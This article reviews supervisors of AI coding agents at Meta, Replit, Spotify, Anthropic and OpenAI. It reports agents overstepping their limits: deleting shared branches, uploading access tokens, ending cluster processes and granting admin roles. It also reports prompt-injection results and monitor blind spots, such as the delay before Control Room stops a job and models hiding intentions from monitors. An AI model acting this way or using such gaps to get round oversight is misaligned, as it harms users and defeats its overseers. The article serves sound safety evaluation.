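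Making the agent wait doesn't guarantee timely advice, though. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* includes a run in which an advisor commented every five steps. At step 10, the agent opened the file at the exact location of the bug, but the advisor wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring. The advisor suggested a fix five steps later, but by then the agent had decided to finish, and it submitted its work without solving the issue.

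### How often the misbehaviour stopped

Nanda and colleagues examined 10,554 trajectories in which Wink intervened during the trial. A language model judge read the steps before the intervention, Wink's advice and the next 15 steps. It counted the agent as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making clear progress.

| Type of problem | Recovered after one intervention | Recovered in trajectories with several interventions |
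|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 94.29% of 963 | 73.78% of 2,414 |
| Tool call failures | 91.63% of 2,604 | 87.92% of 1,531 |
| Specification drift | 87.83% of 1,627 | 78.52% of 1,415 |
| All | 90.93% of 5,194 | 79.07% of 5,360 |

The overall figures don't show that Wink caused the recoveries, because there was no comparison with similar trajectories in which Wink didn't intervene. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the first figure as Wink resolving 90% of the misbehaviours that require a single intervention. Duan and colleagues found that agents in other settings fixed about half of their errors without help. A false alarm can also be counted as a recovery, since a problem that never existed won't come back. Suppose 20 of 100 flags are false alarms and the agent would have fixed half of the other 80 problems on its own. A judge could then count 60 recoveries even if the advice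 had no effect.

Grouping the trajectories by number of interventions also raises the 90.93% figure. If a problem continues after the first intervention, Wink often flags it again at a later check, which moves the trajectory into the group with several interventions. The group with one intervention therefore contains mostly trajectories in which the problem went away.

The researchers checked tens of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that its precision was 85.71%, so about one in seven of the recoveries it reported was wrong. At that rate, the confirmed share after one intervention would be about 78%. The true share could be higher, because the judge was supposed to answer "not recovered" whenever the evidence was unclear.

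### Fewer flags with advice than without

A separate test included the missing control group. On a random part of the live traffic, Wink looked for misbehaviour but gave no advice, which engineers call "shadow mode". On another part, it also sent advice. Wink checked the agent every five steps in both groups.

| | Detection only | Detection and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 711 | 759 |
| Checks | 3,864 | 4,168 |
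| Checks that found misbehaviour | 18.61% | 15.14% |

Advice lowered the rate by 3.47 percentage points, a relative drop of about 19%. The trial is much better evidence that Wink changes what agents do, but the effect is much smaller than the recovery figures might suggest.

The reported p-value of 0.00003 probably overstates the certainty, because it treats every check as independent. Each trajectory had about 5.5 checks, and each check covered the whole record so far, so Wink could flag the same early mistake repeatedly. With $m$ checks per trajectory and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

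$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The p-value would be about 0.02 if $\rho$ were 0.5, and about 0.08 if the checks of a trajectory always agreed. The effect is probably real, but less certain than the published figure implies.

Wink also measured its own success. Its advice was in the trajectory it read at the next check, so an earlier correction might have made Wink less likely to report the same problem again. An independent judge that read both sets of trajectories with the advice removed would have avoided this.

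### The 15-day trial

The main trial used measures that Meta already collected for its agents and that don't depend on Wink's judgement. Wink was on for half of the traffic and off for the other half. Developers couldn't see the reminders, so they had no easy way to tell which group they were in, although an agent's reply sometimes acknowledged a reminder.

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
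|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent's running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

All four changes are relative. For example, the share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, or about two fewer failures per 1,000 calls. The drop in running time was not statistically significant.

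These effects are small partly because the trial compared all sessions, including the many in which Wink found nothing to correct. If Wink intervened in 29% of sessions, and these used as many tokens on average as the others, a 5.3% overall reduction in tokens would mean a reduction of about 18% in the sessions it changed. Sessions with problems are probably longer than average, so the true figure is probably lower. Nanda and colleagues don't state whether the token count includes Wink's own use. If it doesn't, the net overall reduction is less than 5.3%.

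The trial did not measure the quality of the finished work. An agent can use fewer tokens because it avoided a loop or because it gave up sooner, and an engineer may intervene less in a session that ends early. Comparing how often developers kept the agent's code, or how often that code later needed repair, would have helped distinguish these cases. The trial results also don't include separate rates for loops or specification drift, so the evidence that Wink reduces them comes from its own flags and the judge.

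All of the researchers worked for Meta and were testing their employer's system. They warn that the results and the list of misbehaviours might not apply to other companies, and that other experiments may have been running at Meta at the same time and could have affected how common the misbehaviours were. Random assignment should have spread such effects across both groups.

### Why some agents did not recover

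Four members of the team read a random selection of trajectories to find out why agents had or hadn't recovered. Among the recoveries, 39% involved getting out of a loop, and 26% followed a reminder of the original task with an updated plan. Advice not to overdo the work and advice on the right tool arguments each accounted for 17%. In one of these cases, the agent had run tests with the wrong command. Wink told it to run a setup script first, and the tests then worked.

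| Reason for not recovering | Share of coded cases |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored the advice | 37% |
| The agent ended the task too early | 22% |
| The code editor or a tool failed | 19% |
| The task involved a difficult merge conflict | 11% |
| The agent misjudged its own state | 11% |

Most agents recovered after an intervention. When they didn't, the most common reason was that they had ignored the advice. If the coded cases are typical, agents ignored the advice and failed to recover in about 6% of all trajectories with an intervention. Better wording might help in some of these cases, but it wouldn't repair a broken tool. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could escalate from short hints to a full revision of the plan when a problem persists.

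The paper also reports two side effects. Wink's advice sometimes arrived after the agent had already recovered by itself. And when Wink pointed out specification drift, the agent sometimes stopped to ask the user before going on. That may be the right response to an unclear request, but it adds a turn for the user. The paper gives no rate for either side effect. Engineer interventions still fell overall, so if Meta's measure counts these extra turns, they did not outweigh the reduction elsewhere.

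### Other supervisors in production

Trials like Meta's are rare. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agent systems and found much less evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation than from controlled evaluations. Other published accounts of supervision in production lack a randomised comparison.

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) compares an agent system called DunCrew before and after adding a monitor called Governor. Governor uses simple rules instead of a language model, and adjusts their thresholds using results from new runs. It labels each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and inserts a warning when it finds a risky pattern, such as 12 exploring steps in a row. The success rate rose from 88.1% over 101 runs to 94.3% over 246 runs, and average token use fell by 44%. But the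 two groups of runs came from different days and may have involved different tasks, and the difference in success is barely statistically significant. Deng acknowledges that a randomised test would provide stronger evidence.

Runs in which Governor intervened succeeded more often (96.4%) than later runs in which it did not (86.8%). This doesn't show that the warnings helped, because most rules can apply only after several steps, and many of the failures happened in the first few. Deng had included a rule that treated long runs as a bad sign, but switched it off after finding that 97.4% of runs with more than 15 steps succeeded.

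Replit's agent builds whole applications from a user's description. According to ZenML's *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems* (2026), a small, fast model reads the trajectory before each round of the agent's work and selects short instructions from a collection of hundreds. Unlike Meta, Replit prefers needless advice to missed problems, because it expects the agent to ignore advice that doesn't apply. The instructions also disappear after the agent's next action, so a mistaken one doesn't stay in its context.

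Too much needless advice still does harm. In Replit's early tests, the benefit shrank after the third or fourth reminder, and agents became less likely to obey a reminder not to use made-up data when it appeared alongside three or more others. ZenML points out that Replit published no figures for how much the finished system improved reliability.

At Spotify, a supervisor became unnecessary. *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a judge that compared each finished code change with the original instructions, after automatic checks had confirmed that the code built and passed its tests. Across thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter, most often because the agent had done something outside its instructions. The agent corrected its work in half of these cases. Spotify had not yet tested the judge's accuracy, so some of the rejected work may have been good.

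A few months later, two Spotify engineers said in a talk that the judge had been too rigid and had blocked valid changes, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026). As the underlying models improved, Spotify removed the judge and relied on verification steps in the agent's own instructions. The agent still had to pass the automatic checks before it could propose a change.

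## What AI companies report about their own supervisors

The supervisors at Meta, Replit and Spotify mostly watched for unproductive or unwanted work. Anthropic and OpenAI also run supervisors that watch for actions nobody authorised, such as an agent deleting shared data or using a password it found. Spotify could drop its judge as its agent improved, but a more capable agent can do more damage when it takes an unauthorised action. Most public information about these supervisors comes from the companies that built them.

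### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and people who see many of them stop paying close attention. Users could also turn the requests off, but then nothing checked the agent's actions. In auto mode, a supervisor decides instead of the user. The supervision is synchronous, so a risky action doesn't run until the supervisor has decided whether to allow it.

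Anthropic built auto mode partly in response to incidents at the company. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents were working towards the user's goal but went further than the user intended, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The company tuned the supervisor to catch this and honest mistakes, such as assuming that a shared resource is private.

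An action goes through up to five steps:

1. The controller applies fixed rules. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run immediately, and so do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
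4. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. If the second stage confirms the flag, the controller blocks the action. The agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the controller stops the agent and calls the user. If no user is present, the controller ends the run.

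In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches in the shared repository and tries to delete those that match a pattern. Auto mode blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent tries to cancel the job with the most similar name. Auto mode blocks this too, because the job could be someone else's.

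### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes the results because they may contain a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker has planted in a web page or file to take control of the agent.

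With this design, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a search result or made it up.

Anthropic also tested versions of the classifier that read more or less of the agent's record. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because the longer record is harder to read and includes more of the agent's own framing. This is rare evidence on whether a supervisor benefits from reading what an agent writes about its work, but Anthropic gives no figures and added the messages and results together, so either could have caused the decline. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

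The classifier also checks each task before the main agent hands it to a sub-agent. This is necessary because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the sub-agent's record, so a task the user never wanted would look authorised. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews all its actions. If it finds a problem, the controller adds a warning to the results instead of discarding them.

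### Auto mode's misses and false alarms

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions. The first set contained harmless actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained real dangerous actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | False alarms, ordinary use (10,000 actions) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, artificial data leaks (1,000) |
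|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate for actions of this kind could be from about 9% to 30%. The set also can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to detect, the real miss rate is higher.

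In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as permitted by the user. For example, it could take "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

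Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless actions like those in the sample would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be correct. Auto mode's design allows for some false alarms and is meant to limit the disruption rate by making each one less likely to spoil the run. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one retry.

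### Comparing auto mode with human approval

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026. To justify the change, it had to show that the classifier was at least as safe as a typical person approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. During the tasks, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command had no effect. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

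The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the testers' decisions compared with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

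The testers probably had less reason to be careful than real users do, since their own code was not at risk. Real users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are likely harmless, so this doesn't show how often they approve dangerous ones. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they can be more critical in other situations. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is hard to explain by the testers' lack of motivation alone.

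Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each and whether the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the model found harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

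### Outside tests of auto mode

Anthropic also paid outside organisations to look for weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier information beyond the user's messages and the tool calls, including whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

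Apollo tested the new version of the classifier on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading this as a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to get past the classifier.

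A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections. Auto mode defends against these with a separate detector, which scans each tool result and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, with and without each company's supervisor.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, unsupervised | Attacks that succeeded, supervised |
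|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic emphasises that no attack succeeded against auto mode, but almost none succeeded against the same models without it, so the test provides little evidence of whether auto mode helped. It provides better evidence of the benefit of OpenAI's supervisor, Auto-review, which cut successful attacks on Codex by more than two thirds. The comparison between the companies has other limits. Anthropic commissioned the test and notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model not included in the results.

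### How OpenAI monitors its own research

Auto mode protects customers and Anthropic's own staff from an agent's mistakes. OpenAI has described a different system, which monitors models it is still training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for expanding this system: OpenAI's agents had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities.

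The system starts with cheap checks and uses more expensive ones only where they seem necessary, like the filter in SupervisorAgent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides it into four automated layers, followed by a human response:

- *Layer 0* consists of activation probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity. They run on every token that the model produces.
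- *Layer 1* is a reviewer based on a model.
- *Layer 2* is an agent that investigates.
- *Layer 3* is a further automated investigation.

The later layers examine the agent's tool calls, whatever reasoning is available and its full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Anthropic chose not to have its auto mode monitor read the agent's reasoning, but the two approaches can complement each other, since a monitor that reads only actions can still catch an agent that keeps its plan out of its reasoning.

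OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

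This rule treats an uncertain alert as if it were correct. In a hospital or a customer-service centre, pausing work after every uncertain alert might cause more harm than it prevented. Pausing a research run mainly wastes time and computing power, so OpenAI can tolerate more false alarms, at least if the highest-priority alerts are rare.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The Next Web adds that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing power is monitored, so the total amount of computing power that monitoring adds is unknown.

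OpenAI acknowledges that it earlier concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. By August 2026, it required monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and of all use of Astra with tools.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

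Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus vite*, reports that one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures was an alert that did not lead to the expected stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's response, a separate central system that tracks every research job in which a model is running and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

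Control Room works by refusing permission instead of shutting down the agent's program. A model produces text only when a job asks for it, and an agent needs new text for every step. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's announcement, explains the sequence:

1. The monitoring system finds a problem. Depending on the risk, it either sends an alert or pauses the job directly.
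2. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software finds that the job has been stopped and refuses the request, so the agent can't take another step.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from step 3. Checking with Control Room for every request would be slow, so the software stores recent permissions for a short time. A job can therefore keep running on a stored permission after the real one has ended. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

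If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software also refuses all requests that depend on it until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. Failing open would let research continue during a fault, but anyone who disabled Control Room, including an agent, would also disable the means of stopping that agent. The drawback of failing closed is that a fault in Control Room can halt a great deal of research. At the time of the report, this protection covered all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company was extending it to other research.

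Thirty-five seconds is a small part of the total delay if people have to make the decision. With OpenAI's August targets, the longest time from the system picking up a problem to the end of the job's output would be

$$30\ \text{min} + 30\ \text{min} + 35\ \text{s} \approx 1\ \text{hour}.$$

An agent that takes a step every ten seconds could take about 360 steps in that hour. Responders may well act faster. A direct pause by the monitoring system would avoid most of the wait, but a false alarm could then stop a job before anyone checked it. Neither route can undo actions the agent has already taken, so OpenAI also limits what its agents can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* prioritizes containment in isolated environments during research and close monitoring when OpenAI's own staff use a model.

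### Misses that leave no record

Company reports can document rare events that no benchmark would produce. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In the first, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public website instead. In the second, the agent tried to end processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

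Such cases show that agents do these things in ordinary work, but not how often, because the six reports cover only what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. If OpenAI published three in the next half-year, that could mean the models had improved, the monitors had got worse, or OpenAI had become more selective about what it published.

To estimate how much its monitors miss, a company has to look for misses. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents have the same weakness as Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, because somebody had already found them. Simulated attacks may differ from what a model would do by itself, much as planted errors differ from natural ones.

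Audits come closest to measuring real misses, but they need very large samples when problems are rare. If an auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs and finds nothing wrong, the true share of bad runs among all unflagged runs could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 misses per million. For Ash, Stamatis and colleagues had a second model pick out suspicious cases for people to read. This method finds more misses for the same effort, but not those that both models overlook.

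Training can make a monitor's misses harder to find. If a company penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to leave its intentions out of its reasoning instead of giving them up. The monitor would then flag less while the behaviour continued. For OpenAI, monitoring agents without encouraging them to hide or evade is a separate problem. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI places monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that all three have blind spots.

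Companies also have difficulty knowing what would have happened without the supervisor. In Anthropic's three cases, a person might have refused the command, the command might have failed, or the damage might have been repairable. Meta could find this out for Wink by leaving half of its traffic unsupervised, because the faults it was studying mostly wasted time. Doing the same with a supervisor that prevents data leaks would expose the unsupervised half to those leaks. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoided the danger by changing only the text of a request. Anthropic could therefore compare how often people and auto mode blocked a harmful command, but could not measure how much harm the command would have done.
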